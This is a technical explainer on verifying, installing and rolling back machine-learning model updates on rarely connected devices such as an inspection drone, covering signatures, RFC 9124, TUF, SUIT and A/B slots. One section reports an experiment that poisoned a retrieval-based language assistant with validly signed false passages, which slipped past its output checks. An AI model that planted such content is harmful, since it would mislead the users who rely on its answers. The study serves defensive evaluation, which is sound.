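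Another option, also new in version 1.1.0, makes the tool ignore files that are in the folder but not on the list. This prevents a harmless test report added after signing from making an intact package fail, but it also lets an attacker add a second model file without failing the check. A classifier that loads the first model it finds may then pick that file. The classifier can avoid this by opening only files named on the verified list.

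The drone may also start using the model before the check has finished. A developer who wants a fast start might load the model at once and compute the hashes in the background. The drone may then classify several hundred photos before a mismatch appears. Loading an unchecked model can be dangerous because files in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when opened. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after the download and again just before loading it. The second check catches changes in storage since the first, but not changes to the copy in memory.

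Finally, the check may detect a problem without stopping the installation. According to Sigstore's release notes, before version 1.0.1 the command-line tool could fail to verify a signature and then report that verification had passed. It ended with the exit code for success, so an automatic update script, which reads that code, would have installed the forged model even though the error was visible in the log. An earlier release had fixed a related bug in which the tool did not stop after a failed check.

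Testing only with good packages cannot reveal a bug like this, because a broken verifier accepts them too. The operator can send a test drone bad packages, such as one with a changed byte, one with a missing file, one with no signature and one signed with an unknown key. The drone should reject all of them and keep running version 7. The operator should repeat the test after every update to the verifier.

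### What hashing costs

Hashing a small model takes too little time to justify skipping the check. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model of 8.6 gigabytes, takes up to 26 seconds on the processor of a powerful workstation, depending on the hash function. At that rate, about 330 megabytes per second, the drone's model would take 0.06 seconds, and well under a second even on a computer ten times slower. Hashing a 5-gigabyte language model on that slower computer would take about two and a half minutes at every start, long enough to tempt a developer to skip the check.

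Only rough figures exist for larger models. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing 100 gigabytes takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. They also estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours, which implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second. At that speed, 100 gigabytes would take only 36 to 72 seconds, so their estimates are accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

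Standard hash functions are slow on large files because they process blocks in sequence, combining each block with the result from the previous one. In a Merkle tree, blocks are hashed independently, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many at once. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, does this directly in the GPU's memory. Its fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the ordinary method. The gains were smaller for SHA-256 because modern processors have special instructions for it.

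Sentry can also store a hash for each layer, so that a user can tell which part of a model has changed. The signed file takes up 558 bytes with one hash for the whole model, and 294 kilobytes with a hash for each of the 932 layers of the image classifier ResNet152. That is only 0.11% of the model's size, but at 2 kilobits per second the Magnetospheric Multiscale spacecraft would need almost 20 minutes to receive the file, longer than its shortest contact.

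When an update changes only part of a model, incremental hashing avoids rehashing all of it. In a Merkle tree, the program rehashes only the changed block and the values on the path from it to the root. GPT2-XL has about a million 8-kilobyte blocks, so after rehashing one changed block, the program needs about 20 more hashes instead of about a million.

A lattice hash is simpler still to update. The program turns each block, together with its position in the file, into a row of numbers and adds up all the rows. Each column has its own total, which wraps around to zero when it exceeds a fixed limit. If block 5 changes, then

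new total = old total − row for old block 5 + row for new block 5.

The row has to depend on the block's position, because otherwise swapping two blocks would leave the total unchanged.

Incremental hashing saves little when the changes are scattered. If an update changes 1% of the weights, spread evenly over the file, practically every block needs a new hash. An 8-kilobyte block contains 2,048 four-byte weights, so the chance that none of them changes is 0.99^2048, or about one in a billion. The method works best when developers retrain a few whole layers and leave the rest unchanged.

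Incremental hashing can also miss storage faults. The program reuses the old hashes of blocks that the update did not touch, so it does not read those blocks again. If a fault has damaged one of them since the last full check, the new root will still match the expected value. An operator who uses incremental hashing during updates still needs to run a full check from time to time.

The OMS tool currently hashes whole files or large pieces of files, not single layers, so it always has to hash the drone's entire model. This takes a fraction of a second.

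### When the drone cannot verify the update

Suppose the drone has downloaded version 8 but cannot verify it, and it is due to fly tomorrow. If a chunk is damaged, the drone can download it again. A missing signature or an unknown key is harder to deal with, because the file may be good. The operator can keep version 7, install version 8 anyway, or stop using the classifier until someone resolves the problem.

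Keeping version 7 is usually best. The operator knows how well it works, the drone can still fly, and waiting does little harm if version 8 is only slightly better. Refusing the update is also the only safe default against an attacker. If drones install unsigned updates, an attacker can leave out the signature instead of forging one.

Installing version 8 anyway makes sense if version 7 has become dangerous. Suppose that a survey covers 40 cracked insulators. In summer, version 7 misses 6 of them and a good version 8 would miss 4. In a hard frost, version 7 misses 20 and version 8 still misses 4. If version 8 is faulty, it flags nothing and misses all 40. Let p be the probability that the unverified file is faulty. Installing it leads to

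4(1 − p) + 40p = 4 + 36p

missed cracks on average. In summer, this is less than 6 only if p is below 5.6%. In the frost, it is less than 20 as long as p is below 44%. If the signature is missing because of a known mistake at the operator's own server, the risk is probably far below 44%, and refusing the update is the more dangerous course. Broken insulators can bring down a live line.

This calculation has two weaknesses. First, a malicious file may do more than miss cracks. If it could take control of the drone and crash it, and the operator considers that as bad as 4,000 missed cracks, the limit in the frost drops from 44% to 0.4%. Second, p depends on the operator's own policy. It may be low today, but it will rise once attackers learn that the drones accept unsigned updates in cold weather. A person, never the drone, should therefore make the exception, and only for one particular file.

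The best exception is to restore the check another way. The drone returns to its base after each flight, so a technician can connect it by cable, read out the hash of version 8 and phone the developer to compare it. This takes a few minutes, and if the values match and the technician really is talking to the developer, the drone now has a genuine reference. A satellite's operator can't do this because they have only the radio link, so they may have to decide on weaker evidence.

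If the drone stops using its classifier, it can still fly and take photos, and people on the ground can look through them. At three seconds per photo, a survey of 10,000 photos takes about eight hours. In the frost, a day's work is worth it to find most of the 20 cracks that version 7 would miss, but in summer it would hardly be worthwhile. If the model steered the drone instead of sorting its photos, stopping it would mean keeping the drone on the ground, which is possible only before take-off.

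Refusing unverified updates can also help an attacker. Someone who jams the link or damages every signature file can keep version 7 on the drone indefinitely. The operator can limit this by setting a deadline. For example, if the drone has gone ten flights without a verified answer about updates, it stops sorting photos and hands them to people.

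## Old, expired and incompatible updates on devices that are seldom online

A drone that refuses unsigned packages can still install a signed one that it should reject. The package may contain the withdrawn version 6 of the drone's classifier, be meant for drones with a thermal camera, or have expired long ago. A thief may also have signed it with a stolen key that the developer has since revoked.

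To recognise such packages, the drone must check additional fields in the signed manifest. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes eighteen threats to firmware updates and the manifest fields that counter them. Five matter most to devices that are seldom online: an old version, an old version offered to a device that has missed several, a version for other hardware, a delta applied to the wrong base, and a stolen signing key. The document does not cover attackers with physical access to the device.

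### Sequence numbers

To keep an attacker from rolling the drone back to version 6, RFC 9124 requires a sequence number in every manifest, which rises with each release:

1. The developer gives the manifest of version 8 the number 8 and signs it.
2. The drone compares this number with the one it stored at its last installation, 7.
3. If the new number is lower, it rejects the package.
4. After a successful installation, it stores 8.

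An operator who deliberately wants to go back to version 7 needs the developer to sign it again under a higher number. The drone also needs a separate counter for each kind of package, because otherwise a flight-software update numbered 30 would block a classifier update numbered 9.

The number may be a date and time, so that several people can sign releases without keeping a shared count. The device must still treat it as a plain number. If someone enters 2036 as the year by mistake, every drone that installs the package will reject correctly dated updates for the next ten years.

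Under this rule, a device only has to reject lower numbers, so it may accept the same number twice. This helps after a power failure, when the device may have to apply the same manifest again. But if the developer gives two different packages the same number, an attacker can swap one for the other.

A sequence number cannot protect a drone that has missed several releases from installing an outdated one. Suppose the drone is stored over the winter with version 7 while the developer releases version 8, finds a serious flaw in it and replaces it with version 9. In spring, an attacker offers the drone version 8. The drone has no record of version 9, so it installs the flawed version because 8 is higher than 7.

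### Expiry times and clocks

RFC 9124 handles this case with an expiry time. If the manifest of version 8 expires on 31 January, a drone with the correct date will reject it in April. The field is optional because it helps only devices with a secure source of time. A clock inside the device must never run backwards, even across power cuts and firmware updates. A remote time source must prove its identity and stay accurate within known limits. If the time source is flawed, "an old update can be deployed as new".

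Clock drift is rarely a problem, because an ordinary quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses only about ten minutes a year. Power loss is worse, because a board without a clock battery may start up with the date on which it shut down, or with a factory date. The drone can get the time from its GPS receiver, but ordinary civilian GPS signals are not signed, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them.

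The drone can at least reject any date earlier than the newest signed date it has seen. If it last received a signed manifest on 1 November, its clock cannot start before then. This does not stop the attack in April, however, because a drone whose clock starts at 1 November will still accept version 8 for three more months.

A person usually knows the date, so the device can also display the expiry time and ask the user to confirm that the update hasn't expired. This works against an attacker on the network, but not against a malicious user, such as an owner who wants an old flaw back to remove a restriction. For that case, RFC 9124 suggests an online check such as a trusted time server, which a disconnected device can't reach.

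Slow links make it hard to choose the expiry time. Suppose the developer signs version 8 on day 0, and the drone flies on days 4, 11 and 18 and downloads part of the model each time. With an expiry time of 14 days, the package is invalid when the last part arrives. An expiry time of 60 days is long enough, but if the developer discovers a flaw on day 20, an attacker can still install version 8 for 40 more days.

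The operator also has to decide whether the expiry date limits only installation or use as well. If the drone stops running an expired model, anyone who can block the link until the model expires can disable the classifier. According to RFC 9124, when a developer stops issuing updates, the last version should have no expiry time.

### Conditions on the device

The package for the thermal camera may be new, unexpired and correctly signed, because the same developer signs for both kinds of drone. To stop the wrong drone from installing it, the manifest includes identifiers for the devices the package is meant for, and each device compares them with its own. RFC 9124 uses a vendor ID, which identifies the manufacturer, and a class ID, which identifies a set of devices that can all take the same update unmodified. Software can compute the vendor ID as a hash of the manufacturer's internet domain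 name, and the class ID as a hash of the vendor ID together with details such as the model number and hardware revision. Product names are unsuitable because two manufacturers may use the same name in different countries.

A class must be narrow enough to separate devices that need different updates. RFC 9124 lists the version of the runtime library as one possible detail, and this matters for models too. For the drone, the developer should add the type of camera and the number format that the chip supports. But two cameras, three hardware revisions and two runtimes already make twelve classes. To avoid having so many, a device may have several class IDs, one for each part that the developers update separately. If an update to the runtime breaks compatibility with older models, it also changes the runtime's class ID. A drone that missed that update keeps the old ID and will reject a model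 that needs the new runtime.

A delta update also needs the right base, because it fits only one old file. RFC 9124 therefore requires a signed hash of that file in the manifest. It describes it as unlikely that a delta applied to the wrong base would produce firmware that works but is vulnerable. This gives little assurance for models, which can still load and run after such a mistake.

### Withdrawn keys

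An attacker who steals the developer's signing key can sign any model, and every drone will accept it. According to RFC 9124, even if the key is kept in a hardware security module, which signs without revealing the key, an attacker who breaks into the connected server can still have manifests signed.

The developer therefore needs a way to withdraw a key. RFC 9124 recommends that the keys for signing updates be authorized by a longer-lived key, the trust anchor, whose public half is on the device from the start. The drone's developer keeps the private half offline and uses it only to sign a list of the current update keys. If a thief steals key A, the developer creates key B and signs a new list without A. The list has its own sequence number, so nobody can restore the old one. Once the drone has the new list, it rejects anything signed with A.

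This works only once the device receives the new list. A drone sitting offline in a shed continues to trust key A, and a thief who also controls its radio link can block the list. Giving each key an expiry time limits the damage, but also requires a secure clock.

Genuine packages signed with key A also become invalid, so the developer has to sign them again. The drone then needs a new manifest but can keep the model chunks it already has, since their hashes have not changed. Worse, the thief may have signed a package with the highest possible sequence number. A drone that installed it will reject every genuine update, even after the developer has withdrawn the key, unless the trust anchor can also authorise a reset of the sequence counter.

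### Separate signing roles

The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, separates signing roles across several keys and adds snapshot and timestamp files to protect against rollback and freeze attacks, according to Feretzakis and Papaspyridis. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps a device on an old version by hiding newer ones.

TUF has four main roles. Each signs its own small file, with a version number and an expiry time. What a thief can do with a role's key depends on what the other roles still protect:

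| Role | What it signs | What its key alone allows a thief to do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of public keys for all the roles | Appoint new keys for the other roles, and so install anything |
| Targets | Names, lengths and hashes of the released files | Sign a malicious model, but not make it part of the current release |
| Snapshot | The versions of all the targets files that belong together | Nothing, because devices accept only the snapshot that the timestamp names |
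| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is current | Present an old snapshot as current until the files behind it expire |

The protection of the targets role depends on the snapshot containing the hash of the targets file as well as its version number, and on how the server works. Snapshot and timestamp keys are usually online, and the server may automatically sign whatever arrives. A thief who has the targets key and can upload files to such a server needs nothing else. A thief with both the snapshot and timestamp keys can combine genuine targets files from different releases, such as a new classifier with old flight software.

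The root keys are the most valuable, so TUF lets the developer require signatures from several of them, for example three out of five, and keep them all offline. Changing the root keys requires signatures from both the old and the new set. A drone that missed two changes fetches both root files and checks them in order, and only the newest has to be unexpired. If the developer replaces the snapshot or timestamp keys, the drone also discards the version numbers it had stored for those files. It can then accept new files again even if a thief had used the old keys to sign a file with a very high version number.

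The timestamp also makes it easier to choose an expiry time. The developer can keep the list of files valid for a year and sign a new timestamp every day that is valid for ten days. The timestamp is about a kilobyte, so the drone can download it in 0.03 seconds on every flight. If the developer replaces version 8 on day 20, an attacker can show the drone an old timestamp for at most ten more days, instead of 40. The drone still needs a working clock to check the expiry time.

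Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain dozens of small computers from different suppliers. It uses two repositories, each with its own signed files. The image repository lists all released software, and its most important keys stay offline. The online director repository receives a signed report of what a particular car has installed, then signs instructions for that car. A computer that performs the full check installs a file only if both repositories list it with the same hash.

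An attacker who steals only the director's keys can withhold updates or choose unsuitable combinations of genuine files, but cannot introduce a forged one. An attacker with only the image repository's keys can forge a file, but the director will not send it to any car. An attacker with both sets can install anything. Some of the smallest computers check only the director's signature and rely on the car's main computer for the rest, so they are exposed if an attacker has the director's keys and controls the main computer.

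### The SUIT manifest

The IETF's working group on Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) is turning the fields of RFC 9124 into a concrete file format. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig et al., draft of June 2026) describes the format, which uses CBOR, a compact binary encoding that suits small devices. Besides firmware, the format can deliver machine-learning models, according to *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley et al., 2025).

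A SUIT manifest consists largely of commands, such as "compare the class ID", "fetch this file" and "check its hash". For the drone, processing runs like this:

1. The drone verifies the signature before it interprets anything else in the manifest, so that a stranger cannot attack the program that reads it.
2. It checks the format version and the sequence number.
3. It runs the commands that compare the vendor and class IDs.
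4. It fetches the files and checks their hashes.
5. It installs them and verifies the result.

The device checks run before the download, so a drone that receives the thermal-camera manifest rejects it after a few kilobytes instead of spending three flights downloading a model it cannot use.

If a model has several files, the drone can require a single update to specify the model, label list, preprocessing settings and thresholds together. It can also keep an access control list of which key may change which part, so that the supplier of the classifier cannot replace the flight software. Both features are recommended but not required.

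The core format covers sequence numbers, device conditions and the hash of a delta's base, but Moran and colleagues leave expiry times and key replacement to other drafts. *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) covers expiry times. A device that implements only the core format is therefore still open to the attack with version 8 in spring.

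The June draft had not become an RFC by 3 September 2026, although the IESG, the IETF's steering group, had approved an earlier version, number 33, as a Proposed Standard. The IETF working group's status page, *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, lists the current version, number 37, as queued for publication but waiting for a document that it cites. The draft depends on five other SUIT drafts, four of which are in the same queue. The fifth, on update management, is still under review, so the work on expiry times is probably delaying the format.

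### The Raspberry Pi experiment

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much overhead these checks add on a small offline device, a Raspberry Pi 5 running a language model that answers questions from stored documents. The update packages contained 950 passages of text, mostly from Wikipedia, and a search index, but no model weights. Each had a manifest with hashes and a signature, to which they added a sequence number, an expiry time, the name of the signing key and the embedding model that the package was for. An embedding model turns text into numbers for searching, and an index built with one does not work with another.

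They compared two verifiers. The basic one accepted a signature by any key in the device's store and checked the hashes. The layered one also checked the added fields and whether the key had been withdrawn. Both received eleven packages:

| Package | Basic verifier | Layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer version | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected: number not higher |
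| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected: number not higher |
| Expired version | Accepted | Rejected: expired |
| Built for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected: incompatible |
| Signed with a withdrawn key | Accepted | Rejected: key withdrawn |
| Signed with a withdrawn key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected: signature does not match the named key |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
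| One passage changed | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| False passages, validly signed | Accepted | Accepted |

Not counting the package with false passages, the basic verifier accepted six of the nine bad packages and the layered one accepted none. That result is almost guaranteed by design, because the basic verifier doesn't check the fields that were wrong in those six. On the valid package, the basic verifier took a median of 4.53 milliseconds and the layered one 4.55. The extra checks only compare a few values in a manifest that the device has already read, so they should add just as little to an update of a 20-megabyte model, although hashing the model would take longer.

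The first layered verifier kept the withdrawn key so that it could recognise it. It tried the signature against every key in the store, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been withdrawn. An attacker could therefore sign a package with the withdrawn key, name the current key in the manifest, and have the package accepted. After this flaw was found during review, the verifier was changed to test the signature only against the named key, the attack was added to the set, and all the tests were repeated. The verifier rejected all nine attacks, but the people who built it also chose the attacks, so the result does not show how it would do against attacks that nobody thought of.

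They also list five assumptions that they did not test. On the drone, each could fail in a concrete way:

- An attacker cannot reset the stored sequence number. Restoring the drone from an old backup could do exactly that.
- Updates to the list of trusted and withdrawn keys are themselves authentic.
- Each kind of package has its own counter.
- The files that the device verified are the ones it then uses.
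- A power cut during activation does no harm. If the drone stored the number 8 before it had finished installing version 8, it might then reject a second attempt.

The experiment used one device, which generated its own signing key for convenience, whereas a real publisher would keep that key elsewhere. Both authors work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this area. They state that they did the analysis independently of any product, and they have released their code and data.

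### A valid package with false contents

The last package in the table was newer than the installed one, unexpired, compatible and signed with the publisher's current key. To make it, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that the assistant had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated it and gave a wrong answer. These 150 passages made the collection about 16% larger.

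After the update, the assistant gave the planted answer to 14 of the 30 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to the remaining one. The assistant reads the three passages that best match a question, and on average 2.9 of them were planted.

The checks on the assistant's output hardly helped. One withholds an answer if no passage is similar enough to the question. The planted passages repeated the question, so their average similarity was 0.80, above the threshold of 0.50. Two other checks, which test whether the passages support the answer, stopped only one of the 14 planted answers, because the planted passages did support the answers.

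The test shows what a publisher's mistake or a dishonest insider could do to a document collection if the passages target known questions. It doesn't show how many false passages an attacker would need, and it didn't cover the equivalent with weights, such as a classifier trained on wrongly labelled photos. That classifier would also pass a signature check, so the publisher has to find such faults before signing. RFC 9124 acknowledges a similar limit for firmware, where few defences are possible once an attacker controls a trusted signer.

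### Updates that never arrive

The checks described so far apply to packages the drone has received, so none can reveal that a newer one exists. Suppose the developer has released nothing since version 7, or has released version 9 but someone is jamming the link. The drone has received the same data in both cases, so no program on board can distinguish them. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note the same limit in their verifier, whose sequence numbers keep out older packages but cannot detect that someone is withholding newer ones.

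With recent two-way contact, the drone can find out which version is current without a clock. It sends the server a random number, and the server signs a reply that contains this number and the current version. An attacker cannot have recorded the reply earlier, because nobody knew the number. Platforms in regime C2, such as the drone and most satellites, can do this whenever they have a link. Devices in regime C3 may have only a one-way link, in which case they cannot send the number.

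Without two-way contact, the device needs a working clock and a developer who undertakes to sign a new statement every day, whether or not there is a new version. The device can then treat a long gap since the last statement as a warning. Suppose the drone comes out of the shed on 1 April with a working clock, and its newest statement is from 1 November. It can calculate that its information is 151 days old, but not whether it has missed anything. Until it receives a fresh statement, it should install nothing, which keeps out the flawed version 8. It should also report the date of its last statement with every survey, so that people reading the results can decide whether to rely on version 7.

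## Installing the update without leaving a half-changed system

After a drone accepts version 8, its battery can run out while it is replacing version 7. If the drone copies the four new files over the four old ones, a power cut halfway through leaves neither version complete. A safe installation leaves the version 7 files untouched while it stores version 8, then switches to version 8 in a single small step.

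### Seven steps with two slots

Android phones do this with two storage areas, called A/B slots. One holds the working version while the other receives the new one. On the drone, each slot can be a folder for one complete update package. Version 7 is in slot A, and slot B is free. A small program, the launcher, chooses a slot whenever the classifier starts. It reads a record with three entries: the confirmed slot, the slot on trial (if there is one) and the number of trial starts left.

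| Step | What the drone does | What a power cut leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write | Writes the four new files to slot B | Half-written files in slot B. Version 7 starts as before. |
| 2. Flush | Waits until the storage chip confirms that it has stored everything | Files that may have the right names and lengths but lack some data. Version 7 starts. |
| 3. Verify | Reads slot B back and compares it with the manifest | A slot B that the drone has not finished checking. Version 7 starts, and the drone repeats the check. |
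| 4. Mark as pending | Enters slot B in the record as the trial slot, with three starts | Either the old record or the new one. Version 7 starts, or the trial begins. |
| 5. Start on trial | Subtracts one from the starts left, then loads version 8 | Version 8 on trial with two starts left |
| 6. Check health | Tests whether version 8 works | The same as in step 5 |
| 7. Confirm or revert | Enters slot B as the confirmed slot, or deletes the trial entry | Either the old record, which leads to another trial start, or the final result |

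The steps work only in the right order. Operating systems keep newly written data in memory for a while and may write it to the chip in a different order. Without the flush, the new record could reach the chip before the last part of the model, and the launcher would then try a file with gaps in it. The check in step 3 can also pass files that are damaged on the chip if the operating system reads the intact copies in memory, so the drone has to clear that memory before the check.

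The record must survive a power cut too. The drone can keep two copies, each with a counter and a checksum, and always overwrite the older one. At the next start, the launcher uses the newer copy unless its checksum is wrong. The launcher must reduce the count of remaining trial starts before it loads version 8. Otherwise, a model that crashes the computer while loading would never use up its attempts, and the drone would keep restarting forever.

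According to the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*, Android follows nearly the same order. It marks the idle slot as unbootable before writing to it, reads everything back to compare the hashes, and only then selects the slot for the next start. If the new slot still hasn't been marked as successful after several attempts to start from it, the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) returns to the old slot.

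Some small devices allow only one attempt. Apache Mynewt, an operating system for microcontrollers, tests a pending image at the next reboot and restores the old one at the reboot after that, unless it has received a command to confirm the new image. Under this rule, a technician who changes the drone's battery during the health check would undo a good update. Allowing three attempts would avoid this, but a faulty model could then crash the computer three times.

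After a revert, the drone should keep the hash of the failed package. If it doesn't, it will find version 8 on the server again and spend another three flights downloading it.

Two slots protect only the data stored in them. Suppose versions 7 and 8 share a history file of past surveys, and version 8 converts it to a new format on its first start. Going back to slot A restores the old model, but version 7 can no longer read the history. Android's rules therefore forbid an update from changing any partition that the current slot uses, including partitions with only one copy. After the restart, Android also runs its integrity check before most services start, so that they cannot make changes that would prevent a return to the old slot.

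### What the second slot costs

With two slots, the drone needs only 40 megabytes for its classifier instead of 20. A 5-gigabyte language model needs another 5 gigabytes for the second slot, which a small computer may not have to spare. The download needs no third copy, because the drone can write each chunk straight into slot B. Android has done this since version 8.0, and its streamed updates need only about 100 kilobytes of temporary storage.

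Microcontrollers often cannot run a program from just any place in storage. MCUboot's *Bootloader*, the documentation of a widely used open-source bootloader, describes how such devices cope. The new image arrives in a secondary slot, but the device normally runs only what is in the primary slot, so the bootloader has to swap the two. A power failure during an unprotected swap can corrupt both images, as Microchip's *Image Swapping* warns. MCUboot avoids this with a small scratch area and swaps the images piece by piece:

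1. It copies a piece of the new image to the scratch area.
2. It copies the matching piece of the old image to the secondary slot.
3. It copies the new piece from the scratch area to the primary slot.

The bootloader writes a progress mark to storage after each copy. Every piece of the old and new images is always in storage, so after a power cut the bootloader reads the marks and continues from where it stopped.

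The bootloader erases the scratch area many times per update, so it wears out faster than the rest of the storage. In an example from MCUboot's documentation, with a chip that survives 10,000 erasures and a 150-kilobyte image, a 4-kilobyte scratch area lasts for about 267 updates and a 16-kilobyte one for about 1,067. Newer swap methods need no scratch area, only one spare sector (the smallest area that the chip can erase at once).

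MCUboot can also overwrite the old image instead of swapping. This is simpler, and the device can still finish the copy after a power cut because the new image remains in the secondary slot. But the old version is gone, so the device cannot revert if the new one is bad.

Even a careful design can have bugs that take many tests to find. In the forum thread *Mcuboot swap using move will brick device when power interrupted during move*, a user of an older development kit reports that a restart during a swap made the device permanently unusable about once in 50 times. This is one user's experience with one version. At that rate, a tester who cuts the power ten times during a swap has an 82% chance of missing the fault, and would need about 150 power cuts for a 95% chance of finding it.

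### Devices without a battery

Some sensors have no battery and run on energy from light, heat or radio waves, which they store in a capacitor. They lose power many times a day, so interruptions are part of normal operation. Writing to flash memory, the usual storage chip, takes so much energy that these sensors often don't have enough for an update, according to *Energy-aware Incremental OTA Update for Flash-based Batteryless IoT Devices* (Wei, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024).

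*Intermittent OTA Code Update Framework for Tiny Energy Harvesting Devices* (Wei, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a fault-tolerant bootloader for sensors that run on harvested energy. As Raghuwanshi and colleagues describe it, the device splits the update into small blocks and installs them one at a time. When the voltage drops, it saves the current block and the processor's state to permanent memory, separately from the state of its normal work, and continues on the next charge. It does not restart after each block, which saves energy. If a new block of code is longer than the old one, the device puts the excess code elsewhere and adds a jump to it. Retrained weights are usually the same size as the old ones, so they can go in the same place.

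Raghuwanshi and colleagues tested a fault-tolerant bootloader with LeNet-5, a small image classifier. On a 10-millifarad capacitor, the bootloader completed the model update in about 1,350 milliseconds, while the comparison method, FLoRa, never finished. FLoRa holds the whole update in working memory, so it loses the update when the power fails and has to collect it all again. Restarting after a power failure used about 67.5 millijoules with FLoRa and 2.5 millijoules with the bootloader.

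The size of the capacitor makes this result plausible. A capacitor of capacitance C at voltage V stores ½CV². At 3.6 volts, near the upper limit for many such chips, 10 mF holds about 65 mJ, which is less than FLoRa needs for one restart. This resembles a download that restarts from zero on a link that always drops before the end. However, FLoRa is mainly meant for efficient radio transmission, so the comparison shows that updates on these devices need saved progress, but not how the bootloader would compare with other methods that save it. Overwriting the old weights also leaves no complete old model to return to.

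Saving progress does not guarantee correct results if the device keeps working during the update. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AERO*, studied updates that replace parts of a program while it runs, when the device may run an old step followed by a new one that expects different input. In their simulations, an existing method that replaces code immediately had an error rate of 98.3% when the update changed both a heart-rate model and the settings of a data connection.

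AERO, the paper's own method, marks the steps that have to change together and keeps the program from entering that part until AERO has replaced them all. If the program is already there, AERO lets it finish the current round with the old version. Neither AERO nor the earlier bootloader made errors in the simulations, largely because neither design allows the overlap that causes them. The bootloader takes longer because it waits for routine work to finish. The simulations used energy and timing measurements from a real microcontroller, along with recorded solar power, but assumed that the whole update had already arrived.

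### Mixed packages

The drone's classifier can suffer from the same fault without any change to its code if it runs a mixed package, in which new weights are used with the old preprocessing settings, label list or thresholds. This may happen if the operator updates only the model file, if the power fails after the drone has renamed two of the four files, or if the classifier program loads the new model but keeps the old label list in memory. All four files are valid, so they load without an error.

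Suppose the developer has swapped "cracked" and "missing" in the class order of version 8. The drone takes 10,000 photos of a line, of which 40 show a cracked insulator and 10 show a missing one. Version 8 recognises 36 of the cracked insulators and 9 of the missing ones. For simplicity, assume it gives no false alarms.

| | Cracked | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actually on the line | 40 | 10 |
| Reported with the new label list | 36 | 9 |
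| Reported with the old label list | 9 | 36 |

With the old label list, the total is still 45 faults, and an operator who has never inspected this line has no reason to doubt either number. If the repair crew goes to missing insulators immediately and leaves cracked ones for the next planned shutdown, the nine that are actually missing will wait until then. Only 45 of 10,000 photos have the wrong label, so accuracy falls by 0.45 percentage points, and someone who checks 200 random photos would find about one of these errors. If the developer had swapped "intact" and "cracked" instead, the drone would have flagged thousands of healthy insulators, and the operator would have noticed on the first day.

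Keeping an old threshold can do similar damage. Suppose version 8 gives lower scores than version 7, so the developer lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. If the drone runs version 8 with the old threshold, it ignores a cracked insulator that scores 0.45.

The manifest lists all four files under one signature, so the check in step 3 rejects an old label list in slot B. One change to the record switches the whole slot, so a power cut can't switch some files and not others. The classifier program must also read all four files from the same slot and reload them together. If only the threshold changes, the developer still issues a new manifest, but the drone can copy the three unchanged files from slot A instead of downloading them.

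The manifest does not cover software outside the package, such as the camera driver that version 8 may need. MCUboot handles such dependencies by letting each image list the versions of other images it requires, which the bootloader checks before it swaps anything. If a requirement is not met, the bootloader cancels that swap and checks again. In the worst case, the device keeps the combination it had before. If one image has to revert, the bootloader can also revert another that depends on it.

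### What the health check has to ask

The launcher can protect the drone only from faults that the health check detects. *OTA-TinyML* (Sudharsan, Breslin and colleagues, 2022) treats an update as successful when the device starts the new image and reconnects to its online service. Version 8 with the old label list would pass, because it starts, the drone reconnects, and every photo gets a label. The drone would then confirm version 8 and treat slot A as free. Version 9 would then overwrite version 7, the last copy that worked properly.

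Android's check is also narrow. After the restart, Android checks the new system's blocks against their hashes and marks the slot as successful if they match. At the start of the next update, it marks the current slot as successful even if the user interface keeps crashing, because a device that can still receive updates can receive a repair. This rule is sensible for a phone, whose owner will notice the crashes, but a classifier on a drone could become worse without anyone noticing.

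A better check for the drone is a known-answer test, which runs a few stored photos through the whole classifier and compares the results with recorded answers. The test has to compare the final labels as well as the scores, because version 8 with the old label list produces four correct scores but the wrong label.

The check should not depend on anything that may be missing for reasons unrelated to the update. If the drone must reach a server to confirm an update, and it starts version 8 at a site without coverage, it will revert a good model after three starts. The connection test is still useful, because a drone that can no longer connect cannot download a fix. The operator can run it at the base, where a failure to connect probably means a real fault.

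The launcher acts only when the classifier starts, so it can't help if the program hangs without crashing. A watchdog covers this case: it is a timer that restarts the computer unless the program resets it regularly. Finally, the drone should report every revert to the operator. Google's update program for Android typically doesn't tell users that their phone has fallen back to the old version, and a drone operator who wasn't told might believe for months that the fleet was using version 8.

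### Refusing old versions and returning to one

The sequence number that keeps out old packages can also prevent the drone from returning to its previous version. Suppose the launcher compares each slot with a stored minimum version, and the drone raises this minimum to 8 as soon as it installs version 8. If version 8 fails its health check, the launcher will reject version 7 as outdated, and the drone will have no usable classifier. But if the drone never raises the minimum, an attacker can roll it back to version 7.

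The usual remedy is to raise the minimum only after the drone has confirmed the new version. During the trial, the minimum stays at 7, so the launcher accepts both slots. The Android Open Source Project's description of Android Verified Boot, which checks the system's signatures at every start, gives an example with version 42 in slot A and version 43 in slot B. The device can start from either slot while the minimum is 42, but only from slot B once the minimum is 43.

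The drone has to confirm version 8 before it raises the minimum version from 7 to 8. If it loses power between the two steps, the minimum is still 7, and the launcher can raise it at the next start. If the drone raised the minimum first, a power cut would leave it with an unconfirmed version 8 that it could no longer replace with version 7.

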